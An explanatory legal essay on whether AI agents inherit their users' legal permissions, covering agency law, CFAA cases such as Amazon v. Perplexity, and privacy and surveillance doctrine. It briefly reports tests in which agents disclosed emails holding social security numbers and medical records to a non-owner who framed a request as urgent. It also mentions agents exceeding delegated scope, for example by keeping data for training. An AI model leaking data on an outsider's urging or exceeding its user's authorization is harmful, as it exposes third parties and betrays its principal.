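# Should AI agents inherit the legal permissions of the humans they act for?

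## What would it mean for an AI agent to inherit a person's legal permissions?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks for someone, using tools such as a web browser, a camera or a phone line. People could lawfully do much of what they ask agents to do themselves, such as reading a web page, placing an order or sitting in on a call. Under a rule of inheritance, an agent may lawfully do for a person whatever that person may lawfully do. The rule seems close to common sense for a single purchase, but it is harder to accept when the agent works at a scale no person could manage, keeps everything it observes and combines what it finds.

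A resident may look out of her window at the street for as long as she likes, without anyone's permission, and tell a friend whom she saw. Suppose she puts a camera on the sill and connects it to an agent that logs every passer-by for a year, including the time, their direction and who was with them. She can then ask which evenings a particular neighbour came home late. She could have seen any one of the logged events herself, but she could never have produced the whole log. The log seems lawful if the agent inherits her freedom to look; otherwise, somebody has to decide at what point the logging went beyond what that freedom covers.

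The resident is the agent's principal, the person or body it acts for. A principal who is a private person using a product is also its user. The provider is the company that builds or runs the agent. It may receive what the agent observes, so a copy of the log may be stored on a company's server. An agent often has several providers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that when an agent is built on another firm's model, European regulators have to deal with both the model and the finished system, which may have different providers with different obligations.

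Permission here means any legal freedom to observe, collect or do something. Sometimes it exists only because no rule forbids the act, as when a resident looks out of her window. Sometimes another party has consented, as when colleagues agree to let someone join a call. Sometimes the law grants a specific power, such as a police officer's power to carry out a warrant.

These sources of permission apply differently once software takes over. Consent has a scope, and colleagues who agreed to her listening may not have agreed to a transcript. A specific power usually comes with conditions about who may use it, and the holder cannot delegate a few acts, such as voting, to anyone. The absence of a prohibition is the hardest to interpret. Legislators may have considered the act and chosen not to prohibit it, or they may never have thought about it because nobody could do enough of it to matter.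 The resident's freedom to watch the street does not show which of these happened.

### Acting through someone else

Agency law is the body of common law rules for when one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. Its oldest maxim is that acting through another person counts as acting oneself. According to Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law*, these rules serve to let principals act through agents and to prevent principals from escaping the consequences by doing so.

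Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that American courts widely follow, an agency relationship forms when two people agree that one of them, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent then has actual authority to do what the principal has asked for and whatever the agent reasonably understands the request to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who receives a document at 3 p.m. with orders to get it to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Nobody approved that price, but the assistant probably had implied authority to pay it because the job was urgent and the employer set no limit.

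The same test applies to the window example. If a resident tells her agent only to warn her when anyone hangs around the door, a human helper could hardly believe that she also wanted to keep a year's record of faces.

Apparent authority protects third parties by binding the principal to a deal if her own conduct led them to reasonably believe that the agent could act, even if she had privately told the agent not to make it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide, applies the categories of authority to software, treating a user's commands and permission toggles as possible evidence of express authority, and a habit of letting the agent do a certain kind of task as possible evidence of implied authority.

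None of this yet gives the agent a permission. The principal can give the agent authority to act for her, but the law, or some other party, determines what she is permitted to do. As *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) puts it, "The principal's authority never supersedes the law." The maxim attributes the agent's act to the principal, and a court must still ask whether she was free to do that act. She was free to watch the street. The maxim doesn't settle whether she was free to compile a year of other people's movements, because she never did such a thing by herself and nobody ever had to decide whether she could.

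Supporters of inheritance reply that the act stays the same when an agent performs it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) states, "The entitlement remains the user's; only the mode of exercise changes." This is persuasive when the mode makes no difference to anyone else, as when an agent reads aloud a page that its user has open. It is less persuasive on the street, where the neighbour would complain about the mode itself.

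Agency law also fits software badly. A model statute on software contracts uses the phrase "electronic agent" for computer programs, but Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, calls the phrase an oxymoron under that law. Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, explain that a program cannot agree to serve anyone, so the relationship never forms in the way the Restatement requires. A program also cannot fear a lawsuit, which is part of what keeps human agents within their authority. Human agents owe their principals loyalty and care, and if they exceed their authority they may have to pay for the deal themselves, lose their earnings or face punitive damages.

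It can also be unclear whom the software serves. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues, 2026) observes that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while a model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. Outsiders can shape it too. The paper cites tests in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing social security numbers, bank details and medical records after someone other than the owner described a request as urgent. The camera agent may therefore act for its developers or for an outsider, even if the resident believes it works for her alone.

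### Tool, representative or third party

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, so courts and legislators have to classify it in one of three ways.

The law can treat an AI agent as the user's tool. The Restatement already does, holding that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them", a line that Wu (2026) relies on in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similar view in August 2026 when it held that a shopper, not the agent's provider, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). If the agent is a tool, there is no second party to inherit the user's permissions. The resident watches with her camera much as she might with binoculars, and she is the one who made the log.

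A person whose AI agent inherits their legal permissions also takes on responsibility for what the agent does. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional blog post, proposed that users should be responsible for what their AI tools do, including crimes, unless the software wildly departs from its instructions. Holding the agent responsible instead can look like an excuse. After its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

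If an AI agent is a tool, its acts count as its user's acts, but the user may still not be allowed to use that tool. A person who is free to overhear a conversation at the next table may commit a crime by planting a microphone under it. On this view, then, an agent automatically inherits a person's legal permissions only where those permissions don't depend on the tool used.

If courts instead treat the agent as a representative, like an employee, the user's permission does pass to it, but with limits. Wu draws on the principle that delegated authority extends no further than the purpose for which someone conferred it. The resident's freedom to watch the street would therefore cover an agent that warns her of a stranger at her door, but not a provider that uses the same footage to train its own product. This view handles the provider better than the tool view does. It is less helpful on the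 problem of scale, because keeping the year-long log is within the agent's authority if the resident asks for it.

The remaining option is to treat the agent's provider as a separate third party. Wu compares this to sending a friend to the shop, where the friend needs their own permission from the shop. On this view, the provider doesn't inherit the user's permissions and needs its own.

How much a court's choice of label matters depends on where the permission came from. If someone has consented to the user and to nobody else, the choice can decide the case. It matters rather little on the street, because if no rule stops the resident from watching, usually no rule stops the provider either. The harder problem there is whether logging is the same act as looking, and that problem remains whichever label the court picks.

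Desai and Riedl firmly favour treating AI agents as tools. They warn that describing software as a legal agent could lead to legal personhood for software, with liability shields for the companies behind it. They still use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and then look for engineering that meets them. An agent that buys a book must go through the seller's application programming interface, the channel by which one program makes requests of another, so the seller's software can limit what the agent does. Developers can require an agent to report to its user, and software is far less able than an employee to depart from instructions. Desai and Riedl find current engineering inadequate on loyalty, and argue that developers should train models on the fiduciary duties, including the rule against conflicts of interest.

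They also criticize Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting third parties. The criticism is fair, but their own third parties are mostly sellers, who deal with the agent and can refuse its orders. The passer-by never deals with the camera agent, may not know that it exists and has no interface through which to refuse it. Perfect loyalty to the resident would not help the passer-by and might make matters worse.

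### The imagined human

One can try to avoid classification by asking what would follow if a human had done the same thing. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the fictive approach. He starts from the premise that the law imposes duties on persons, so a program that is not a person cannot literally break it, any more than a cow can. Calling an AI agent's action illegal is then shorthand for saying that it would have been illegal if a human had taken it.

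The idea has attractions, which O'Keefe sets out before rejecting it. It requires no new kind of legal entity, and it matches what people probably mean when they accuse a chatbot of infringing copyright. Lawyers reason similarly about immunity when they ask whether a king's act would have been unlawful if he could be prosecuted. Legislators have used the idea too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites bills in California, New York and Illinois that defined certain harms by reference to conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. California's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2024. A Rhode Island bill took the same approach to negligence and intentional torts, using "an adult human of sound mind" as the standard.

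Under the fictive approach, an agent's act is unlawful exactly when a human's would be. This comes close to inheritance, because any act that would be lawful for the human user is then lawful for the agent. Anything that weakens the fictive approach therefore also weakens the general case for inheritance.

O'Keefe's main objection is that the comparison requires an act that a human could have performed. In 2025 he described AI agents as somewhat humanlike because they took instructions in ordinary language, used software made for people, and mostly did one task at a time at about human speed. He did not expect this to last. Agents might soon read dozens of books a day with perfect recall, keep memories that never fade, delegate work to copies of themselves, and deal with hundreds of people at once. Judges and jurors would then have to decide whether an act that no human could perform would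 have been illegal if a human had performed it.

The fictive approach, in which a court imagines a human doing what the AI agent did, is hard to apply to an agent that logs everyone's comings and goings from a resident's window for a year. The court could imagine the resident glancing up a hundred thousand times, and each glance would be lawful. Or it could imagine a team of watchers working in shifts to record and file everything they see, which might well look like harassment. Both descriptions fit the same log, and the fictive approach includes no rule for choosing between them.

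He also objects that under the fiction, a law addressed only to AI agents could never apply, because no human could break it. Courts would struggle to develop rules for new situations, such as when to count several copies of one model as a single actor. This matters for observation, because a hundred agents on a hundred windowsills, all running the same model and reporting to one provider, may be a hundred residents looking out or one very large observer. O'Keefe adds that under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, so applying the doctrine to an AI agent would require a second fiction.

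His remedy is to place actual legal duties on AI agents. In *Law-Following AI*, he and his colleagues call such an agent a "legal actor", an entity that bears duties but need not have any rights. A legislature could then write a rule about year-long logs that applies directly to the software keeping them, but it would still have to decide what the rule should be. Duties on the software may also be unnecessary, since a legislature could forbid the resident or the provider to keep the log without changing the agent's legal status. The objection about the missing human holds either way, and it is the one that matters for the window camera.

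### Why cases about the police come into it

Most American court cases about devices that extend human senses involve the police. These cases arise under the Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A search in this sense is a government intrusion, and officers usually need a warrant from a judge for it to be reasonable.

The amendment binds only governments. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors keep papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because no official had taken part in the theft. The resident therefore cannot conduct an unconstitutional search of her street on her own, however good her camera is. But if the police enlist her, she becomes an instrument of the government and the amendment applies to her. It would very likely also apply to an agent she runs at a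 detective's request.

The modern test for a search comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening and recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles, where Charles Katz was passing on betting information. The government argued that this was not a search, since the device never penetrated the booth and Katz was visible through the glass. The Court disagreed, reasoning that Katz had shut the door to keep out the "uninvited ear", not to avoid being seen. Under the test that later courts adopted from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion, a person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable.

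*Katz* supports arguments both for and against the resident. The Court also said that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public, and someone walking down a street exposes their face, direction and company to anyone at a window. A police officer watching from that window would not be conducting a search. Yet the Court recognized Katz's claim not to be heard even though he could be seen, so a person can give up protection from one kind of observation without giving up protection from others.

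Such reasoning applies to private agents only by analogy, and only in part. When a court finds that police surveillance was a search, it does not usually ban the method. Officers can still use it if they show a judge probable cause, but the resident has no equivalent procedure. A legislature that applied the idea of a reasonable expectation of privacy to her camera would have to decide what happens when she violates it, such as a limit on how long she may keep the log or a right for the people in it to sue.

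## May an agent use an account or website that its user may use?

It is harder to argue that agents inherit their users' permissions on websites than on a public street, because a website's operator can turn visitors away and nobody controls the view of a street. But websites also supply the best examples in favor of inheritance, because an agent that shops or reads for one person often does just what that person would have done in the same browser.

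Cameron Pattison, Seth Lazar and four colleagues made the fullest argument for letting agents inherit their users' permissions online in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, in July 2026. They argue that an authorized delegate needs no second entitlement, so the entitlement stays the user's and only the way it is exercised changes. For example, a shopper with an Amazon account may search for a kettle and buy it. If she sends an agent instead, Amazon still deals with the same account and customer.

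Pattison and colleagues support this with two comparisons. In medicine, a surrogate who decides for an incapacitated patient carries the patient's authority, so a hospital that ignores the surrogate ignores the patient. They also compare an agent to a browser, since a site should not make access depend on which browser a visitor uses. The browser comparison fits most users better, because a surrogate steps in when the patient cannot act, but the shopper could buy the kettle herself and loses only some time if Amazon blocks her agent. The medical comparison is much closer for a blind shopper who cannot use the site alone.

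They propose three principles. Under delegation, anyone who may use a service should ordinarily be free to use it through an authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking. The agent must stay within the scope its user authorized and obey the limits that bind the user. Under transparency, sites must disclose which agents they block and why, and agents must identify themselves and the people they act for. Under proportional restriction, a site may restrict agents only to deal with concrete risks. The restriction must serve that aim, be the mildest measure that would work, and do no more harm than good.

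Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud, safety and the privacy of third parties as grounds for restricting agents. They would also let a support group or similar forum be reserved for humans. They are suspicious of restrictions that lock in customers' data or protect a company's market position. A shop worried about fraud might therefore require the user to confirm each purchase, but it could not cite fraud to exclude every agent if confirmation would solve the problem.

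They also explain why agents deserve better treatment than the bots that sites have fought for decades. Most older bots did things that no human visitor could do, such as copying a competitor's entire price list, and did them for a company's profit. They concede that an agent can work on that scale too, but say its developers can limit it to tasks that its user could have done.

The concession limits the argument. The argument covers an agent that compares three kettles, but it is much less clear that it covers one that checks every kettle on the site each hour for a year. The shopper may open any of those pages, so the hourly agent has inherited her permission if she is bound only by legal limits. If her slowness and boredom also count as limits, the agent has not inherited it, but then most of what makes agents useful would also fall outside the permission.

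### Objections from the website's side

The argument starts from the premise that the user is entitled to use the site. But when a site requires an account, that entitlement comes from the operator, who agreed to let her in on certain terms, and Amazon's terms restrict automated access. If Amazon never consented to agents, the shopper has no permission to use one, so her agent cannot inherit that permission from her. Pattison and colleagues can answer this only through proportional restriction, by denying that a company with power over other people's lawful conduct may attach whatever conditions it likes. That may be right as policy, but it would considerably change American law, which mostly lets businesses choose their terms.

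Sites also commonly forbid users to lend their accounts to friends. If a site may turn away a friend who has the user's password, it arguably need not admit the user's AI agent either. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend may get something for free that the friend would otherwise have paid for, while an AI agent gains no private benefit and was never going to become a customer.

This is true of the software, but the provider may well gain something. Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent led to the main court case on these questions, receives screenshots of what its users see on Amazon, which could include prices, recommendations or past orders from inside their accounts. Some benefit to the provider is harmless, since browser makers also profit when people use their browsers. The reply fails when the provider gets something the site would have sold or withheld, such as a record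 of what thousands of logged-in shoppers see.

Pattison and colleagues address one such case, an agent that scrapes training data for its model's provider. They say this exceeds what the user delegated and count it as wrongdoing. The rule is sound, but a site cannot tell whether a provider deletes a screenshot after the task or keeps it. Their reply to the comparison with a friend therefore works only if the provider uses the data just for the user's task and can prove it. The reply also omits other reasons for refusing friends, such as password security and the need to know who is responsible for an order.

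Server load is a more straightforward problem. Platform companies told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one user's query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. At that rate, if one visitor in ten switched to an agent, a site would have to handle almost three times as many requests. Pattison and colleagues attribute most of today's automated load to training-data scrapers, which their principles would not protect. A site can also slow agents down or charge them instead of banning them. Still, an agent that opens 20 pages to find an answer is not obviously doing the same thing as a user who opens one page to find it.

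Advertising is harder to settle because an agent may fetch a page without displaying the advertisements that pay for it. Pattison and colleagues compare this to using an ad blocker, which is lawful, and suggest that lost revenue may not be a legitimate reason to block agents. The comparison shows only that visitors have no duty to look at advertisements. Publishers may also refuse to show articles to people who use ad blockers, and many do. The loss matters more to a small newspaper than to a large platform that profits from other publishers' work. Pattison and colleagues expect licensing deals and small payments by agents to replace some of the lost revenue, in which case agents would pay for pages their users could have read for free.

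Two of Pattison and colleagues' principles conflict when a person wants to read anonymously. A person can usually read a public web page without identifying herself, and the delegation principle allows her agent to read it too. But the transparency principle requires the agent to identify itself and the person it works for. They suggest that the agent could show that somebody has authorized it without naming that person, perhaps with a certified credential. Her name would stay private, but the agent still wouldn't inherit all of her freedom to read, because it must reveal that it is an agent and a site can block it for that reason.

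### The law before AI agents

American website operators have often relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law. It makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. A company can also sue under it if the intrusion cost at least $5,000 within a year. A claim requires both access and a lack of authorization, and the earlier cases mostly depended on whether there was authorization.

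*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016) concerned a company that gathered people's social network contacts in one place and, with its users' consent, used their Facebook accounts to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent a letter ordering the company to stop and blocked its internet address, but the company switched addresses and carried on. The court accepted that the users' consent was arguably enough to authorize its access at first, but held that it was no longer enough once Facebook revoked access. The judges compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun, since the bank does not have to let him in just because the friend consented.

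This comes close to a rule that an agent cannot inherit its user's permission to use an account, because the users' permission stopped counting as soon as the site objected. The judges did protect outsiders in one way, by adding that breaking a site's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for his work. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was allowed into every part of the system he had entered. The test is whether a person may access that part of a computer, regardless of their purpose. The CFAA is therefore a poor remedy for someone worried about what agents keep and combine. If a user may open a page, she does not violate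 the CFAA by opening it with a plan to have an agent store it for ten years.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied this idea to the open web. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop, as Facebook had told Power Ventures, but the judges found that copying public pages was probably not access "without authorization", because nothing restricts access to such pages in the first place. LinkedIn still won in the end. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, recounts that a district court found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. hiQ then accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

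When shopping agents arrived, their providers faced little legal risk under the CFAA for accessing public pages. But under *Power Ventures*, a site could still bar an agent from a password-protected account, even if the user had authorized the agent to use it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for a kettle, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser.

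The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explained this arrangement to the appeals court in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organizations joined. The judges considered it the clearest account of the technology, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). The brief's most important point was that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's.

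Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use the store. Ropes & Gray reports that Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competing product. It also said, in a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), that Comet stores users' login details only on their own devices.

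On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while a case continues. She relied on *Power Ventures*. By Cooley's summary, her view was that Amazon had not authorized the access, whether or not its customers had. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop, and had sent private user data to its own servers. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. Within about a week, the Ninth Circuit suspended her order while Perplexity appealed.

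At the appeals hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. That comparison would put Perplexity in the position of the man at the bank. Judge John Hinderaker doubted that a 1986 law suited AI at all, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, which the statute requires.

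The court rejected the key comparison on 4 August 2026 and vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion held that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not access them. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which the judges read as meaning a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Since *Van Buren*, access has meant entering a system or part of one. The judges held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

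Even if the Assistant is a tool, it could be the user's or Perplexity's. Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because, although the user chose the kettle, Perplexity's servers determined the steps that led to it. The judges decided the question by which machine contacted Amazon. They distinguished *Power Ventures*, in which an earlier panel had assumed without much analysis that the company itself had accessed Facebook. They also drew on *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that collected data already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but in both cases only the user's browser contacted the site.

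The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule matters even in a civil suit because the same words of the CFAA also define a crime. The judges feared that, under Amazon's reading, ordinary people could face criminal liability for using an AI browser. Amazon's claim under California law also failed. The California statute may define access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but it still applies only to the person who causes the access. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

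The ruling gives inheritance only limited support. The court held that the provider never accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether Amazon's refusal could override the user's consent. It did not hold that a user's authorization passes to her agent's provider. A future court that finds that a provider did access a site's computers will still have *Power Ventures* to apply.

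The court also left the screenshots largely unexplained. Under its ruling, Perplexity can receive information from inside a password-protected account without having accessed the account in the legal sense. That makes sense in a law about breaking into computers, because the user allowed the pages to leave her own computer. But a shopper's freedom to see her order history does not obviously entitle a company to a copy, and the court had no reason to decide whether it does.

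The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They confined the holding to access under the CFAA, the Assistant's dealings with Amazon and the record before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for the Assistant's actions. In a footnote, they preserved Amazon's ability to regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

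On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court rejected Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September and left the ruling in place. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Amazon alleges that Perplexity's servers did not operate as the company had told the judges. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted its own, the August ruling will lose its main factual basis. The district court does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint by early December 2026.

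### What websites can still do

The August ruling protects Perplexity from one kind of claim, but it does not require Amazon to give the Assistant access. In September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, a personal agent made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from the agent. Customers who used Muse to shop there saw a notice that access by an unauthorized agent "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use", which they had agreed to. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

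Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that passwords are kept in secure storage, where Muse cannot see them. Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages. Under the principles of Pattison and colleagues, the complaints about identification and passwords would be good reasons for some restriction, though perhaps only a requirement that Muse identify itself and handle logins differently. The complaint about personalization looks more like an attempt to protect Amazon's own way of selling.

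Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is somewhat persuasive when applied to a company that offers shopping as a product to millions of people. It is weaker from the shopper's point of view. She has an account, Amazon wants her as a customer, and she may see the agent as a way of using the shop rather than as another business between her and Amazon.

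Contract law is now a site's most obvious legal option. A user who has agreed to terms that ban agents may lose her account or face a claim for breach if she uses one. A claim against the agent's provider is harder because a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, but hiQ had agreed to the site's terms and lost. The user could also be liable under the CFAA. If she is the one who accesses the site, she may be the one who lacks authorization when her agent gets past a block. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in a comment beneath McCarthy's post on the ruling whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users under the statute. The judges' worry about criminal liability for ordinary people suggests that they would resist this, but they did not rule it out.

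Treating the agent as the user's tool leaves the user to blame for what it does, and Goldman sees no easy solution. If courts enforce every contractual ban, people could break the law by accident while doing ordinary things online, but if courts ignore the bans, the law won't protect a site that has clearly refused agents.

Sites may also sue for trespass to chattels, a tort that protects movable property, including computers, from interference. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court stopped a company from collecting auction listings with a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically. The crawler generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, but the judge was more concerned about what would happen if other companies did the same. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had emailed tens of thousands of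 its staff, because his messages neither damaged nor impaired its computers.

After *Hamidi*, a shopper whose agent buys a kettle is unlikely to be liable for trespass to chattels, but a provider whose agents flood a site with requests is at greater risk. The outcome may depend on whether a court attributes the load to each user or to the provider, because a million shoppers might together bring a server down even though each adds a trivial load. The Ninth Circuit's approach to the CFAA treats the users as the ones who enter. If judges applied that approach to trespass, they would have to weigh each user's load separately, and a site could suffer real harm without anyone having caused enough of it to be liable. Judges have room to avoid this result because the Ninth Circuit left tort claims open.

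### Agents that run on the provider's servers

Many agents work outside the user's own browser. A provider can run a browser on its own machines, log in with details the user supplied and send her only the result. The shopper asks for the same kettle and may notice no difference, but now the provider's computer requests the pages from Amazon.

Ropes & Gray warns that this design could lead to a different result and advises companies to keep the user's device as the point of contact with other sites. The risk is real because the absence of contact between the two companies' servers was central to the August ruling. A provider that logs in from its own machines looks much more like Power Ventures, and the CFAA's definition of "whoever" expressly includes companies.

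But the judges' other reason would still apply, because the agent would be just as much a tool and the user would still have chosen the task. Goldman points to the *Cablevision* case, in which a company stored television recordings for its customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. If that reasoning extended to access, the user could count as the one accessing Amazon even when the browser runs in a data centre.

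Goldman also recalls an older case with the opposite outcome, which Ticketmaster won in 2007 against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As he understands the murky facts, the brokers ran the software while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses, which made the requests harder to block. He expects courts to examine how much each provider does, and to treat the provider as the legally relevant actor once its role passes a threshold that nobody has yet defined.

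It would be odd for a shopper's permission to depend on where her browser runs, since the location makes no difference to what she or Amazon wants from the sale. But a company that runs the browser may hold her login details and can see every page directly, so it has more opportunity to keep or misuse what she sees. A better test than location would be who controls the account and what the provider retains, but the CFAA gives courts little basis for applying it.

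### A presumption of authorization

In an essay in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Wu argues for a presumption of authorization. A court would assume that an agent acting for a user shares her authorization unless the site showed why it does not. Chesney took the opposite approach, under which the agent's provider needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Pattison and colleagues' delegation principle has much the same effect as Wu's presumption.

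How much the presumption changes depends on what it takes to rebut it. If a letter from the site is enough, little changes, because Power Ventures also arguably had permission until Facebook told it to stop. The presumption would then help mainly on sites whose operators have never mentioned agents. That is still useful, since a user should not have to guess whether silence means refusal. If the operator must show concrete harm, the presumption is much stronger, and an operator that cannot show it would have to serve unwanted agents on computers it pays for.

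The stronger version is easiest to defend where the user has a stake of her own in the account, such as her messages, money or medical appointments, because a site that blocks her agent restricts her access to something that belongs to her. It is harder to defend for a shop, where she is only an invited visitor and can go elsewhere. Wu's limit on delegated authority should apply in both cases. Permission to fetch a bill covers the screenshots the task requires, but does not allow the agent's provider to keep them for training.

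American courts are unlikely to create the stronger version on their own. Antitrust law offers little help, as Pattison and colleagues acknowledge, because the Supreme Court affirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies generally have no duty to aid their competitors. They see more promise in the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive and unfair practices. A site that advertises unrestricted access while secretly slowing or blocking agents may be deceiving its customers. But the site can end the deception by announcing the block, as Amazon did with Muse, and the shopper's agent would still be blocked. A general right to bring an agent would probably need legislation, and by mid-2026 Congress had got no further than a senator's discussion draft.

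## When does a device turn lawful looking into a search?

Nobody needs an operator's permission to look at a street, so any limit on what a camera and an agent may do there has to come from general law. American judges have developed much of that law by deciding whether police officers carried out a search when they looked from a place open to them, usually with the help of a device. The judges' decisions bind only the government, but they gave detailed reasons for treating a better view as a different act from ordinary looking.

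### Lights, aircraft and lenses

The oldest of the main cases, *United States v. Lee* (1927), arose during Prohibition. In February 1925 a Coast Guard boatswain found a motorboat beside a schooner 24 miles from land, in waters known as Rum Row. He shone a searchlight on the motorboat, arrested the three men aboard and seized 71 cases of grain alcohol. The Supreme Court ruled that using the searchlight was not a search and compared it to using a field glass. Justice Louis Brandeis noted that nothing showed the boatswain had explored below decks. As far as anyone knew, the liquor was on deck, where any passing sailor could have seen it in daylight.

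The Supreme Court treated a flashlight the same way in *Texas v. Brown* (1983). At a nighttime checkpoint, an officer shone his light into a car and saw the driver drop a knotted party balloon. He bent down for a better view and noticed vials and white powder in the glove compartment. The lead opinion, for four justices, found no search because any member of the public could have looked into the car from the same angles. The officer could not see through the balloon, but he knew from earlier arrests that dealers packed drugs that way. Justice Lewis Powell wrote separately that officers may use their training to make deductions that other people would miss.

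In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police could not see over the two fences around a back garden, so they hired a plane and identified marijuana plants from 1,000 feet. Five of the nine justices held that this was not a search, since anyone flying over who glanced down could have seen the plants. The majority thought it irrelevant that the officers had special training and had flown there to inspect this garden. The officers also took a photograph, but the Court left it out of its analysis because an officer had identified the plants with his own eyes. He testified that the photograph did not show their true colour.

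On the same day, the Court decided *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), which involved a camera. The Environmental Protection Agency had hired a photographer to fly over a 2,000-acre chemical plant at heights between 1,200 and 12,000 feet. His mapping camera cost more than $22,000, and magnifying its pictures revealed power lines half an inch thick. The same five justices found no search. They considered the plant's open areas more like a field than a garden, and they noted that mapmakers commonly used such cameras. They saw no constitutional problem in a camera that "enhanced somewhat" what a person could see. They added that using satellites or other equipment not generally available to the public might require a warrant. They also noted that no human face was identifiable in the pictures.

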